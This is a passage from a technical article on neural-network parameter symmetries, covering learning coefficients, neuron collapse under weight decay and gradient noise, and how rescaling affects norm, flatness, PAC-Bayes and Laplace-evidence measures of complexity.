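where m is a whole number, the multiplicity. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all settings and gives more weight to those that fit the data. After n examples, most of the weight is on settings with K below roughly 1/n. If their volume shrinks slowly as n grows, the data have few things to determine, and the expected value of K for the averaged prediction is small. It is about λ/n.

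In a regular model with D parameters, K is bowl-shaped around a single best parameter setting. The region with K below ε is an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(D/2) and λ = D/2. This is why 2λ serves as an effective parameter count. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) stresses that for neural networks, λ also depends strongly on the data.

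The table gives λ for one neuron with one input and no bias. For ReLU, w is positive and the target is a multiple of ReLU(x).

| Feature | Target | K near a perfect fit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·ReLU(wx) | t·ReLU(x), t ≠ 0 | proportional to (aw − t)² | 1/2 |
| a·ReLU(wx) | zero | proportional to (aw)² | 1/2 |
| a·tanh(wx) | a non-zero tanh feature | a bowl in two dimensions | 1 |
| a·tanh(wx) | zero | roughly proportional to (aw)² | 1/2 |

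In the first row, the perfect settings form the curve aw = t. The region where K is below ε is a strip around this curve whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives the general rule for two parameters that λ = 1/k when K behaves like the k-th power of a smooth coordinate. Here k = 2, so 2λ = 1, which matches the one dimension that rescaling leaves.

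A tanh neuron has no continuous symmetry, so at a non-zero target both parameters, a and w, count and λ is 1. At the zero function λ drops to 1/2, because every point on the cross formed by the lines a = 0 and w = 0 gives a perfect fit. With a and w between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.0001, the region a²w² < ε around the cross has an area of 0.22, about 700 times that of the disc a² + w² < ε. Dividing ε by 100 shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100, but the area around the cross by a factor of only about 7.

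The drop is larger with more inputs. If the network has no output constant, a tanh neuron with ten inputs and a bias has λ = 6 at a non-zero target but still only 1/2 at the zero function.

The local version of λ, which measures the volume near a single setting of the weights, can differ between settings that compute the same function. For a GELU neuron with three inputs, no bias, incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, the local value is 1/2 if a is zero and w is not, because only changes in a matter. If w is zero and a is not, changes in all three incoming weights matter, and the local value is 3/2. The smallest local value determines λ. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) uses this contrast in experiments on a GELU or ReLU network, comparing five settings that all compute zero but differ in how many neurons are switched off by having zero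 incoming weights.

The standard theory requires K to be analytic, but *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) points out that K need not be analytic for a ReLU network. In the simple ReLU cases in the table, K is a polynomial, so it meets this requirement.

### What a spare neuron costs

Suppose that the target is a single tanh feature of one input and the network has two tanh neurons without biases. The first neuron is enough, so the second is spare. It can be spare in several ways:

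| Second neuron | Rank of the derivative | Half the rank | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, w unrelated to the first neuron | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| a = 0 and w = 0 | 2 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Same w as the first neuron | 2 | 1 | 5/4 |

The last two rows have the same rank but different coefficients, and in both, half the rank underestimates the coefficient. In the last row, a step in the direction that separates the duplicates changes the output in proportion to the square of the step, so K grows with its fourth power. Such a direction adds 1/4 to λ, compared with 1/2 for an ordinary direction.

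*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the formula for the last two values. In general the formula gives upper bounds, but for tanh networks with one input, the lower of the two values matches the exact coefficient that Aoyagi found in 2009, so the two-neuron network has λ = 5/4. A one-neuron network has λ = 1 and a regular model with four parameters has λ = 2, so the spare neuron adds a quarter of what its two parameters would normally add.

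With many spare neurons the discount is much larger. Near the setting where all weights are zero, a tanh network without biases computes

c₁x·Σaᵢwᵢ + c₃x³·Σaᵢwᵢ³ + c₅x⁵·Σaᵢwᵢ⁵ + …

with fixed numbers c₁, c₃ and so on. If the incoming weights are small, the higher powers are tiny, whatever the outgoing weights are. Kurumadani turns this into a shopping rule. The budget is the number of spare incoming weights, a term with the m-th power costs m, and one buys the cheapest terms first, but no more terms than there are spare outgoing weights. The number of terms bought, including a fraction of the last one, is what the spare neurons add to 2λ.

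With 100 neurons and the zero function as the target, the powers can sum to at most 100, a limit that 1, 3, 5, …, 19 reach exactly. These ten terms give λ = 5, whereas half the parameter count is 100.

The sign flip does have an effect here. Because tanh is odd, its series has no even powers, and its terms each use more of the available total. The series for e^z − 1 has every power, so the same total covers 13 terms and part of a fourteenth, and the local coefficient at the all-zero setting is about 6.8 instead of 5.

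Either duplicate neurons or zero neurons can give the lowest coefficient. For a tanh network with one input, one output and a non-zero target, duplicates of a useful neuron give the lowest coefficient, or tie with zero neurons, when there are up to nine spare neurons. With more than nine, zero neurons give the lowest coefficient.

All these savings depend on how simple the target is. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* reports experiments in which the estimated λ rose as the target became more complicated. The covering exponent applies to the whole class of functions, so it does not improve when the target is simple.

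### Fixed points of flips and swaps

A sign flip leaves a neuron's parameters unchanged only when they are all zero. The feature is an even function of the parameters, meaning that negating them all does not change its value, so its derivative at zero is zero. A tanh neuron therefore loses all d + 2 dimensions at this point, although the flip removes none anywhere else.

Swapping two neurons changes nothing if they have the same w, b and a. For tanh neurons, swapping the two and flipping the signs of all their parameters also changes nothing if one neuron's parameters are the negatives of the other's. In both cases, the pair loses d + 2 of its 2(d + 2) dimensions.

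Ziyin, Xu and Chuang prove a general version in *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2025). If a reflection reverses r perpendicular directions in parameter space and training starts at a point that the reflection leaves unchanged, the network trains exactly like a model with r fewer parameters. In a larger network, they checked this count on a two-layer part with ten inputs, 64 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Each hidden neuron has 20 weights, so if k neurons are stuck, the part's 1,280 parameters should have at most 1,280 − 20k independent gradient directions. The measured ranks never exceeded this limit at the start or end of training.

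The flip is sufficient but not necessary for the loss of dimension at zero. GELU has no sign flip, yet a GELU neuron with all parameters equal to zero also has zero derivatives, because GELU(0) = 0. For an exponential neuron at zero, however, the derivative with respect to a is e⁰ = 1, so a small step in a changes the output. Neurons with a = 0 and non-zero w lose their incoming dimensions for any activation, which the flip does not explain.

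### How weight decay removes a neuron

Random initialisation almost never produces zero or duplicate neurons, but training can. A theorem in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2023) gives a general reason.

Suppose a reflection of the parameters leaves the loss unchanged, and add a weight decay penalty γ‖θ‖², where γ sets its strength. By the theorem, when γ is large enough, every minimum of the total (loss plus penalty) lies on the mirror, the set of parameter settings that the reflection leaves in place. Moving from a setting at distance s from the mirror to the nearest point on it lowers the penalty by γs². The loss may rise, but because it is even in s, it has no first-order term and can rise by at most a constant times s². If γ exceeds that constant, the move always lowers the total. The constant exists because Ziyin assumes a limit on how sharply the loss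 can curve downwards.

For a tanh neuron, the mirror of the sign flip is the single point where all its parameters are zero. With one input, no bias and the squared error ½(a·tanh(wx) − y)², the average loss near zero is approximately

½E[y²] − aw·E[xy] + γ(a² + w²)

where E stands for the average over the data. Since aw is at most (a² + w²)/2, the penalty wins whenever 2γ is larger than |E[xy]|. For example, if y = 0.1x and the inputs have mean square 1, the neuron vanishes once γ exceeds 0.05. In a larger network, the error left by the other neurons takes the place of y.

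In ordinary linear regression, y = vx, by contrast, the same penalty shrinks v but never makes it exactly zero. The threshold appears because the feature depends on the product of two weights, and the penalty shrinks both.

A mirror symmetry is again sufficient but not necessary for strong weight decay to remove a neuron. It also removes ReLU neurons, which have no sign flip, because a ReLU feature is at most the product of |a|, the length of (w, b), and the length of the input extended by a 1, so the same comparison with the penalty applies.

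Swapping two neurons is also a mirror symmetry, so strong weight decay makes neurons identical. Ziyin trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, and measured how strongly the neurons in its second-to-last layer were correlated. The neurons formed blocks that responded alike when the network was trained with weight decay, but such blocks were rare without it.

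### How gradient noise does the same

Earlier work had found that training can collapse even without weight decay. Fukumizu and Amari showed that the stationary points of a smaller network reappear in a larger one, where the extra neurons are zero or duplicates. In *Stochastic Collapse* (2023), Chen, Kunin and colleagues then found that the attraction towards such settings depends on a competition between the curvature of the loss and the noise from training on a few examples at a time. More noise strengthens the attraction, which can draw the parameters towards saddle points and even local maxima of the training loss.

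For instance, when the tanh neuron's weights a and w are near zero, one training step on a single example (x, y) with learning rate η adds ηxy·w to a and ηxy·a to w. This multiplies the sum a + w by 1 + ηxy and the difference a − w by 1 − ηxy.

Suppose that ηxy is 0.6 for half of the examples and −0.5 for the other half. Its average is 0.05, so training on all examples at once would make a + w grow by 5 percent per step, or about 130-fold in 100 steps. Training on one example at a time instead multiplies a + w by 1.6 and by 0.5 equally often. One step of each kind multiplies it by 0.8, so after 100 steps it is typically about 1/70,000 of its original size. The difference a − w is multiplied by 0.4 and by 1.5 equally often, so it shrinks too, and the neuron vanishes even though it would have helped to fit the data.

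Ziyin shows that, in general, a direction collapses if the logarithm of the factor's absolute value is negative on average. A higher learning rate, smaller batches or noisier labels make collapse more likely.

Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, studied sets of parameters that gradient training never leaves, whatever the data and loss. They prove that symmetries produce every such set in generic two-layer networks with an analytic, non-polynomial activation. Symmetries here include maps that preserve the function only to first order, which covers the zero GELU neuron. For two exponential neurons, the only such sets are the settings where both neurons are identical, all the other settings, and the whole space. Equal incoming weights alone do not define such a set, because neurons with different outgoing weights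 receive different gradients and their incoming weights drift apart.

Neurons do vanish in deep tanh networks. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility in deep learning*, Ly and Gong (2025) trained a 12-layer tanh network on handwritten digits, half of them with corrupted labels, using noisy gradients and weight decay. Several neurons in the last hidden layer vanished. Training from 65,025 starting points on a grid in parameter space produced 1,772 different combinations of vanished neurons. Which neurons vanish is close to unpredictable. When two starting points differed by the smallest amount the computer can represent, they led to different combinations in 48 percent of pairs. Even so, networks from neighbouring starting points disagreed on only about 2.9 percent of inputs.

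### Removing the symmetries

Ziyin and colleagues propose a method called syre, short for "symmetry removal". It adds a fixed random vector θ₀ to the parameters before computing the loss, but applies weight decay to the unshifted parameters. Weight decay then pulls the network towards a random point near zero, which almost surely lies on no mirror, instead of towards zero. They prove that if the original loss has only countably many reflection symmetries, then with probability one the sum of the shifted loss and weight decay has none. Without weight decay the method would have no effect, because the shift only relabels the parameters.

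The recommended shift has a standard deviation of 0.01/√d for a layer of width d, about a hundredth the size of the usual initial weights. The values of σ₀ below are in units of 1/√d.

Syre made little difference in ordinary training. In a comparison that used ten runs, an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 had about the same test accuracy with and without syre when σ₀ was below 0.2. Syre helped in settings that the researchers chose because collapse was a known problem there.

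One of these was self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to represent images without labels. They trained an 18-layer network with a two-layer "projection head" on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of images, and then fitted a linear classifier to the representations before and after the head. The second column of the table gives the share of near-zero eigenvalues in the learned features. A high share means the features use few dimensions.

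| Training | Near-zero eigenvalues | Accuracy before the head | Accuracy after the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70% | 46.8% | 22.2% |
| syre on the head, σ₀ = 0.1 | 0% | 46.8% | 31.7% |
| syre on the head, σ₀ = 0.01 | 0% | 46.2% | 32.5% |
| syre on all layers, σ₀ = 0.1 | 0% | 44.6% | 30.7% |
| syre on all layers, σ₀ = 0.01 | 0% | 45.4% | 32.4% |

Ziyin and colleagues conclude that symmetry explains about half of the gap between the two layers. The gain after the head is at most 10.3 points of the 24.6-point gap, so about 40 percent is a better estimate. This symmetry is a rotation of the last weight matrix, not a flip or swap of single neurons.

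Syre also helped networks that learn one task after another. A small convolutional network learned ten versions of the digit dataset, each with its pixels in a different order, with a weight decay of 0.01. The standard network collapsed completely after the sixth task, while the syre network kept nearly all its dimensions and its accuracy. A simulated four-legged robot also learned to walk while the friction of the ground changed every five million steps. Averaged over five seeds, the standard method lost performance quickly, weight decay alone did better, and weight decay with syre did best.

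In a third test, four-layer networks with 300 neurons per layer classified digits under increasing weight decay. The standard networks lost dimensions and accuracy when weight decay was strong or the inputs were scaled down, and syre reduced both declines.

A full set of dimensions does not guarantee that the neurons do useful work. In the tanh example, syre moves the minimum for a + w from zero to

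2γs₀ / (2γ − E[xy])

where s₀ is the sum of the two random shifts. With E[xy] = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, this is 2s₀, which is still tiny. The neuron is no longer exactly zero, and a sensitive enough test would count its dimension, but it contributes almost nothing. The accuracies are therefore better evidence for syre than the eigenvalues.

### When collapse helps and when it wastes capacity

A vanished neuron is a loss only if it could have learned a real signal. In the tanh example, weight decay removes a neuron near zero if the correlation E[xy] on the training data is below 2γ. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, x has mean square 1, and y is pure noise with variance 1. The true correlation is zero, but the measured one is typically about 0.01 in size. With γ = 0.01 the threshold is 0.02, so about 95 percent of such neurons return to zero instead of fitting noise, while a neuron with a true correlation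 of 0.1 survives. With γ = 0.05 or more, that neuron vanishes too, and the network loses a real signal.

Noise in the gradients selects in a similar way, since collapse is most likely where the signal is weak compared with its variation between examples. Chen and colleagues show that this can improve generalization, but they show this only for a linear network that learns from another linear network. Ziyin and colleagues trained networks with 300 hidden neurons on the outputs of a randomly generated network and replaced up to 80 percent of the labels with random ones. The standard network used fewer dimensions as they replaced more labels, but the syre network did not. They report only the number of dimensions, so the experiment does not show whether using fewer dimensions reduced the error on new examples.

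Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, that collapse makes a network's complexity independent of its width. They argue that weight decay keeps all neurons within a bounded region and merges those that come too close together, so only a limited number of different neurons fit, however wide the layer is. They compare this to Occam's razor. In their experiments with two hidden layers, the number of dimensions in the learned representation stopped growing with width when they used weight decay or noisy gradients. They conjecture that different neurons must stay a minimum distance apart, but prove it only in a special case.

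The learning coefficient also suggests a lower effective dimension, since spare neurons add little to it when the target is simple. But it describes a Bayesian average over all weight settings, including many where the neurons are only close to zero or to each other. Gradient training ends at one setting, and if that setting is on a mirror, where a neuron is exactly zero or two neurons are identical, further training cannot move it off.

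This matters most when the task changes. A neuron at exactly zero receives no gradient from any new data, and one near zero recovers slowly. If ηE[xy] is 0.001 on the new task, a tanh neuron's weights take about 11,500 steps of full-batch training without weight decay to grow from about one millionth to one tenth. A network that lost neurons because the first task was simple may therefore be too small for the second, although its parameter count has not changed.

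## Bounds based on norms, priors and flatness

Covering bounds grow with the number of free parameters, so they become useless when a network has far more parameters than examples. Other guarantees depend on the size of the weights, how sharply the loss curves around them, or how far they lie from a prior guess. These quantities can stay small even in a very large network. But researchers usually compute them from the weights, and in a ReLU network every weight setting in an orbit computes the same function. If a quantity changes along the orbit, the same function gets different guarantees.

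### Weight decay along an orbit

For one ReLU neuron, half the sum of squares that weight decay penalises is, after rescaling by α,

½(α²‖(w, b)‖² + a²/α²) = |a|·‖(w, b)‖ + ½(α‖(w, b)‖ − |a|/α)²

The last term is zero when |a| = ‖(w, b)‖ and positive otherwise, so the smallest penalty on the orbit is |a|·‖(w, b)‖, which rescaling does not change. For the hinge (2, −1, 3), this minimum is 3√5, or about 6.71.

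In a network that minimises the training loss plus weight decay, every neuron must be scaled to minimise its own penalty, because otherwise rescaling it would lower the total penalty without changing the loss. The penalty on the whole network is then the sum of |a|·‖(w, b)‖ over its neurons, which is the sum of the absolute outgoing weights if every (w, b) has unit length. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this equivalence in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). Deng and colleagues credit the finding that weight decay balances neurons to a 2015 paper by the same three researchers and a 2021 paper by Parhi and Nowak.

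A penalty on the absolute sizes of the outgoing weights favours a few features over many. Suppose there is a single training example with target 6, and two unit-length features have the values 3 and 2 there. The first feature can fit the example by itself with an outgoing weight of 2, which gives a penalty of 2. The second would need a weight of 3, and any fit that gives both features positive weights has a penalty between 2 and 3, so the fit with the smallest penalty uses only the first feature. A penalty on the squared outgoing weights would instead lead to a fit that uses both, with weights of about 1.38 and 0.92.

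*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* shows that once a network has more neurons than training examples, weight decay makes it equivalent to an infinitely wide network with the absolute-size penalty, so adding more neurons no longer helps.

Weight decay sometimes leaves out the biases. *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) proves the same equivalence for that case, with ‖w‖ in place of ‖(w, b)‖. With one input, |a|·|w| is the change in slope at the neuron's kink, which is 6 for the hinge above. Including the bias multiplies this by √(1 + t²) for a kink at position t, so weight decay then also favours kinks near zero.

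*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), a study of one-input ReLU networks, gives a simple example. Its target function has two hinges of slope 0.2 that face outwards from kinks at −1/3 and 1/3. When the penalty includes biases, each hinge adds at least 0.2·√(1 + 1/9) to it, so the smallest possible penalty is about 0.42 for any network with at least two neurons.

With several outputs, the length of the outgoing weight vector replaces |a|. *PathProx* (2022) extends the product of lengths to deep fully connected and convolutional networks. In these networks, one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so the paper groups the products by odd-numbered layers.

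None of this applies to tanh, which has no rescaling symmetry. Weight decay on a tanh neuron therefore also limits how steep its feature can be.

### Error bounds from norms

A limit on the sum of |a|·‖(w, b)‖ also limits overfitting. Let M be this sum and R the greatest length of any input with a 1 appended. Apart from the output constant, the network's function is M times a weighted average of features with unit-length (w, b) and outgoing weights of 1 or −1. An average can't fit random labels better than the best feature available, so ten thousand neurons can overfit no more than one freely chosen neuron of size M. For a loss that changes no faster than the prediction, the gap between training and test error is at most of order MR/√n, regardless of the number of neurons.

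Norm limits also change how the metric entropy grows as the accuracy ε gets finer. Deng and colleagues list a 2017 bound by Bartlett and co-authors that limits the norms of the weight matrices and compares functions only at the sampled inputs. It gives an entropy that is a multiple of 1/ε², whereas counting dimensions gives (S − H)·log(1/ε) to leading order. For the earlier network with ten neurons, 784 inputs and 7,851 effective dimensions, if the multiple is 1, the norm bound gives 100 at ε = 0.1 and the dimension count gives 18,078. At ε = 0.001, they give 1,000,000 and 54,233. The norm bound is therefore smaller only at coarse accuracy.

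In deep networks, path norms are constant on every orbit. A path runs from an input or a bias to the output, and the simplest path norm adds up the absolute products of the weights along all paths. Rescaling a neuron multiplies one factor by α and divides the next by α in the product for each path through that neuron, so the product stays the same. For the hinge (2, −1, 3), the path norm is 3·2 + 3·1 = 9, and for the equivalent setting (1, −1/2, 6) it is 6·1 + 6·½ = 9. Replacing every weight and bias in a fully connected ReLU network with its absolute value and setting every input to 1 makes the output equal the path norm, so one calculation adds up all the paths, even when there are an enormous number of them.

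*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses path products to bound how far two networks' outputs can differ. Rescaling either network leaves this difference unchanged but can make the ordinary distance between their weights arbitrarily large. Path products don't change under rescaling, so they avoid this problem without minimizing the distance over all rescalings, which may be hard to compute.

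### The norm difference that training conserves

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Under gradient flow, each ReLU neuron conserves the difference

‖(w, b)‖² − a²

The loss is constant along an orbit, so its gradient is perpendicular to the orbit direction (w, b, −a). Moving against the gradient therefore changes ‖(w, b)‖² and a² at the same rate. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino derive this for networks without biases in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks* (2024).

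This difference stays constant during training but changes along an orbit. The hinge (2, −1, 3) has a difference of 5 − 9 = −4, while the equivalent setting (1, −1/2, 6) has 1.25 − 36 = −34.75. Because training preserves any initial imbalance, the size of the final weights and the curvature of the loss there depend partly on the initial scale, not only on the learned function.

The difference can also restrict what a neuron learns. If it is −4, then a² is at least 4, so the outgoing weight a cannot pass through zero to change sign. Nurisso and colleagues show that, with several inputs, one output and k neurons with negative differences, the weight settings that preserve those differences form 2^k disconnected pieces. Training cannot move between pieces, so it may be unable to reach the best network. Many pieces are equivalent up to reordering and rescaling neurons, so the number of essentially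 different pieces grows only linearly with k. Starting each neuron with incoming weights of larger norm than its outgoing weight avoids the problem.

Finite step sizes break the conservation law, and so does weight decay. If the penalty is γ/2 times the sum of squared weights, the difference shrinks like e^(−2γt) over training time t, which gradually balances the neuron. A tanh neuron has no continuous symmetry, so the argument gives no conserved quantity for it.

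### Why flatness depends on the scale

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Flat minima often generalise better in experiments, which suggests using flatness as a measure of complexity. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling the weights undermines the usual measures of flatness.

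A single neuron without a bias computes a·ReLU(wx). If the inputs are positive with mean square 1 and the target is x, the loss for positive w is ½(aw − 1)². Every such setting with aw = 1 fits perfectly, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues a² + w² and zero.

| α | (w, a) | Half the sum of squares | Path norm | w² − a² | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
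| 10 | (10, 0.1) | 50 | 1 | 99.99 | 100.01 |
| 100 | (100, 0.01) | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

All three settings compute the same function, but the largest curvature grows 5,000-fold. Dinh and colleagues prove that this method can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large at any minimum where the Hessian is non-zero. In a deep network, if the Hessian has rank r and the smallest layer has k weights, the method can raise at least r − k eigenvalues above any chosen value at once.

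The number of non-zero eigenvalues is 1 in every row, which is the effective dimension of this network. We can therefore measure dimension by rank, but not by the size of the curvature. The Hessian-based effective dimensionality from the first section, which adds up λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues, depends on both. With α = 1, it is 0.67 in the first row and 0.99 in the second.

Another definition of flatness fails for a different reason. It measures the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its lowest value. In the example, this region is a strip around the curve aw = 1 that narrows as w grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is infinite for every minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with non-zero weights in both layers, so all of these minima are equally flat by this measure.

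Another definition measures flatness by the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. For a distance of 0.1, the rise is about 0.01 at (1, 1) but 0.5 at (10, 0.1), where a step of 0.1 can reduce the outgoing weight to zero. Dinh and colleagues could not find the same problem when the search for the largest rise was limited to a random subspace.

Their result rules out explaining generalization by raw flatness alone. Flatness may still be linked to generalization in the networks that training finds, since training does not pick points on an orbit arbitrarily.

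One fix is to measure curvature relative to the size of the weights. In the example, the curvature in the w direction is a², and multiplying it by w² gives (aw)² = 1 everywhere on the orbit. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) defines such a measure for a chosen layer of a deep network and proves that rescaling neurons or whole layers doesn't change it.

A different approach replaces flatness with the probability that random weights compute the learned function. This probability is a property of the function, so it is the same for every weight setting on the orbit. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) tested this by rescaling a network with α = 5 in the middle of training, and the estimated probability did not change. But rescaling also produced large gradients, which could push later training steps to a different function.

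### PAC-Bayes bounds and the choice of scale

PAC-Bayes bounds turn the idea of a prior over weights into a guarantee. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, the prior. Training then leads to another distribution Q, the posterior, often a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The bound concerns a network drawn at random from Q. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

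average true error ≤ average error on the n examples + √((KL(Q‖P) + log(1/δ) + log n + 2)/(2n − 1))

The bound depends on the divergence KL(Q‖P) and does not explicitly include the parameter count. This divergence is small if training needs to move only a little probability away from the prior P.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, show that this divergence can grow without limit along an orbit. In their example, the network is a single ReLU neuron without a bias, the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero, and each weight in the posterior has a standard deviation equal to the size of its trained value. With trained weights (1, 1) and a prior variance of 1, rescaling the posterior by α gives a divergence of

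α² + 1/α² − 1

This is 1 at α = 1 and about 99 at α = 10. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root term rises from 0.08 to 0.24. At α = 100 it is 2.24, which makes the bound useless because the error cannot exceed 1. The random networks compute the same functions with the same probabilities in all three cases.

The bound holds for all posteriors at once, so it remains valid even if the best rescaling is chosen after training. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that with a zero-centred Gaussian prior, the divergence is a strictly convex function of the logarithms of the rescaling factors, and exactly one set of factors minimises it. Their algorithm adjusts one neuron at a time and always converges to this minimum, much like the balancing method of Stock and colleagues.

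The best rescaling factors do not necessarily balance the weights, because the posterior's noise also affects the divergence. Consider a hidden neuron with 784 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, and a posterior much narrower than the prior. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones scales their noise by the same factors, which brings 784 of the distributions closer to the prior's width and takes 10 further from it. The change in noise alone lowers the divergence by 774·log 2, or about 536. The larger squared incoming weights offset part of this reduction.

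Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected digit classifiers with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and on a convolutional classifier of small colour photographs with about 5.2 million. Choosing the best rescaling typically reduced the divergence to a quarter and the bound to half, consistent with the bound's square-root dependence on the divergence. Some bounds that had been above 1 fell below it. The rescaling did not change the classifiers, so the entire improvement came from a better description of the same random functions.

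### Working on the quotient

Optimising one factor per neuron still leaves some redundancy, because the same factors apply to every network drawn from the posterior. Moving to the quotient removes the rest. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, split the divergence exactly:

KL over the weights = KL over the quotient + average KL within the orbits

The last term compares how the prior and the posterior spread probability along each orbit, and it has no effect on predictions. Because it is never negative, the bound on the quotient is at least as good as the one on the weights.

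Rouchouse and colleagues describe each ReLU network by its path products and the signs of its weights. The signs are necessary because ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x) have the same path product, 1, but are different functions. The exact divergence can be computed only in toy cases because, even if all weights are independent Gaussians, the path products are not Gaussian, and products that share a weight are not independent. The best fixed rescaling gives a computable upper bound.

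Aladrah and Anselmi avoid this problem in their experiments by putting simple distributions on the quotient. In one experiment, they fit a curve with 64 cosine coefficients, only three of which are non-zero in the target. Each coefficient is a product of two parameters, so it has the same rescaling symmetry as a ReLU neuron. They compare a Gaussian prior with the same prior multiplied by |v|^(−1/2) for each coefficient v. This factor comes from the geometry of the orbits and favours coefficients near zero.

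| Experiment | KL, Gaussian prior | KL, geometric prior | Bound, Gaussian prior | Bound, geometric prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine curve | 585.6 | 347.3 | 0.128 | 0.100 |
| Attention layer | 2,288.3 | 2,263.3 | 0.301 | 0.300 |

The bound fell by 21 percent for the curve but by less than half a percent for the attention layer. In the attention experiment, the geometric factor increased the divergence for narrow Gaussian priors. As expected, a prior favouring small coefficients suits the curve, which has 61 zero coefficients. Both priors are defined on the quotient, so these numbers measure the effect of the choice of prior, not the gain from removing the orbits. That gain cannot be negative, but the experiments do not show how large it is.

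### Laplace approximations

Bayesian methods also use a prior over weights to compare models. The evidence for a model is the probability of the training data, averaged over all weight settings in the prior. The Laplace approximation estimates it from a single peak, by fitting a Gaussian around the trained weights θ. With S parameters, the approximate log evidence is

log-likelihood − ½·log det(C + ρI) + (S/2)·log ρ − (ρ/2)‖θ‖²

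Here C is an estimate of the curvature, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is the precision (one over the variance) of the Gaussian prior. The usual procedure is to choose the ρ with the highest evidence.

Rescaling leaves the likelihood unchanged but alters ‖θ‖² and the determinant. Pal and Rai calculate the effect for one ReLU neuron without a bias. If both weights are 1 and the sum of the squared inputs is 100 times the noise variance, the best ρ is 0.50, but rescaling with α = 10 reduces it to 0.01.

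They then trained a classifier of clothing images with two hidden layers of 64 neurons and rescaled it at random 20 times. Across the rescaled versions, the log evidence varied by up to 34,700, the chosen precision by a factor of up to 4.14, and the predicted probability of a class by up to 0.26. Retraining the network from different starting points changed the log evidence much less, with a standard deviation of 884 compared with 8,900 for the rescalings.

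The variation can reverse a comparison between models. Pal and Rai compared image classifiers with hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons. At fixed representatives of the two orbits, the log evidence was 12,400 higher for the narrower network. Rescaling the narrower network strongly and the wider one weakly reversed the result in all 400 comparisons.

Moving each network to a fixed representative before the fit reduced the range of the log evidence from 34,700 to less than 0.02. It also raised a convolutional classifier's average confidence from 53 to 64 percent, closer to its accuracy, which stayed at about 77 percent. Predictions from three residual networks did not improve, because training had already left their weights close to a balanced setting.

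Invariance does not determine which representative is right. For the clothing classifier, the log evidence was −47,000 with one choice of representative and −59,400 with another, though each value stayed the same across all 20 rescalings. Pal and Rai choose the representative by the evidence, which is a choice of prior. In networks with normalization layers, the method works only in some parts, such as the last layer. There is no proof yet that its algorithm always converges for representatives between the two extremes, except for the balanced one.

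### Counting the copies of a mode

Sign flips cause a different error. A Gaussian prior with equal variances gives the same density to each of the 2^m·m! equivalent settings of a typical tanh network with m neurons. Each copy therefore contributes equally to the evidence, but a Laplace approximation at one of them counts only that one. Its log evidence is too low by

log(2^m·m!) = m log 2 + log m!

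For a hundred neurons, the correction is 433. It is accurate only if the peaks around the copies barely overlap. If some neurons are almost zero or almost identical, the copies lie close together and the full correction counts the same region more than once.

Adding the missing copies does not affect predictions, because all the copies compute the same function. The correction also cancels when comparing networks of the same width. But between tanh networks with 64 and 128 neurons in one hidden layer, it shifts the log evidence by 336 in favour of the wider network. For ReLU networks, only the reorderings count as separate copies, so the shift is 291 per hidden layer, which is small compared with the 12,400 in Pal and Rai's comparison.

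The correction does not grow with the number of examples n. In a regular model, each dimension lowers the log evidence by about ½ log n. For the tanh network with 1,201 parameters and 100 neurons, the total reduction is about 5,531 at n = 10,000, compared with a correction of 433. A continuous symmetry removes one dimension per neuron, which raises the log evidence by ½ log n per neuron, or 4.6 at this n, while a sign flip raises it by log 2, or 0.7.

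The same number appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, where the divergence within the orbits is exactly log(2^m·m!) if the posterior lies entirely around one copy and the prior treats all copies equally. Working on the quotient removes this term. For a hundred tanh neurons, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a total divergence of 2,000, this lowers the square-root term in the bound from 0.317 to 0.281.
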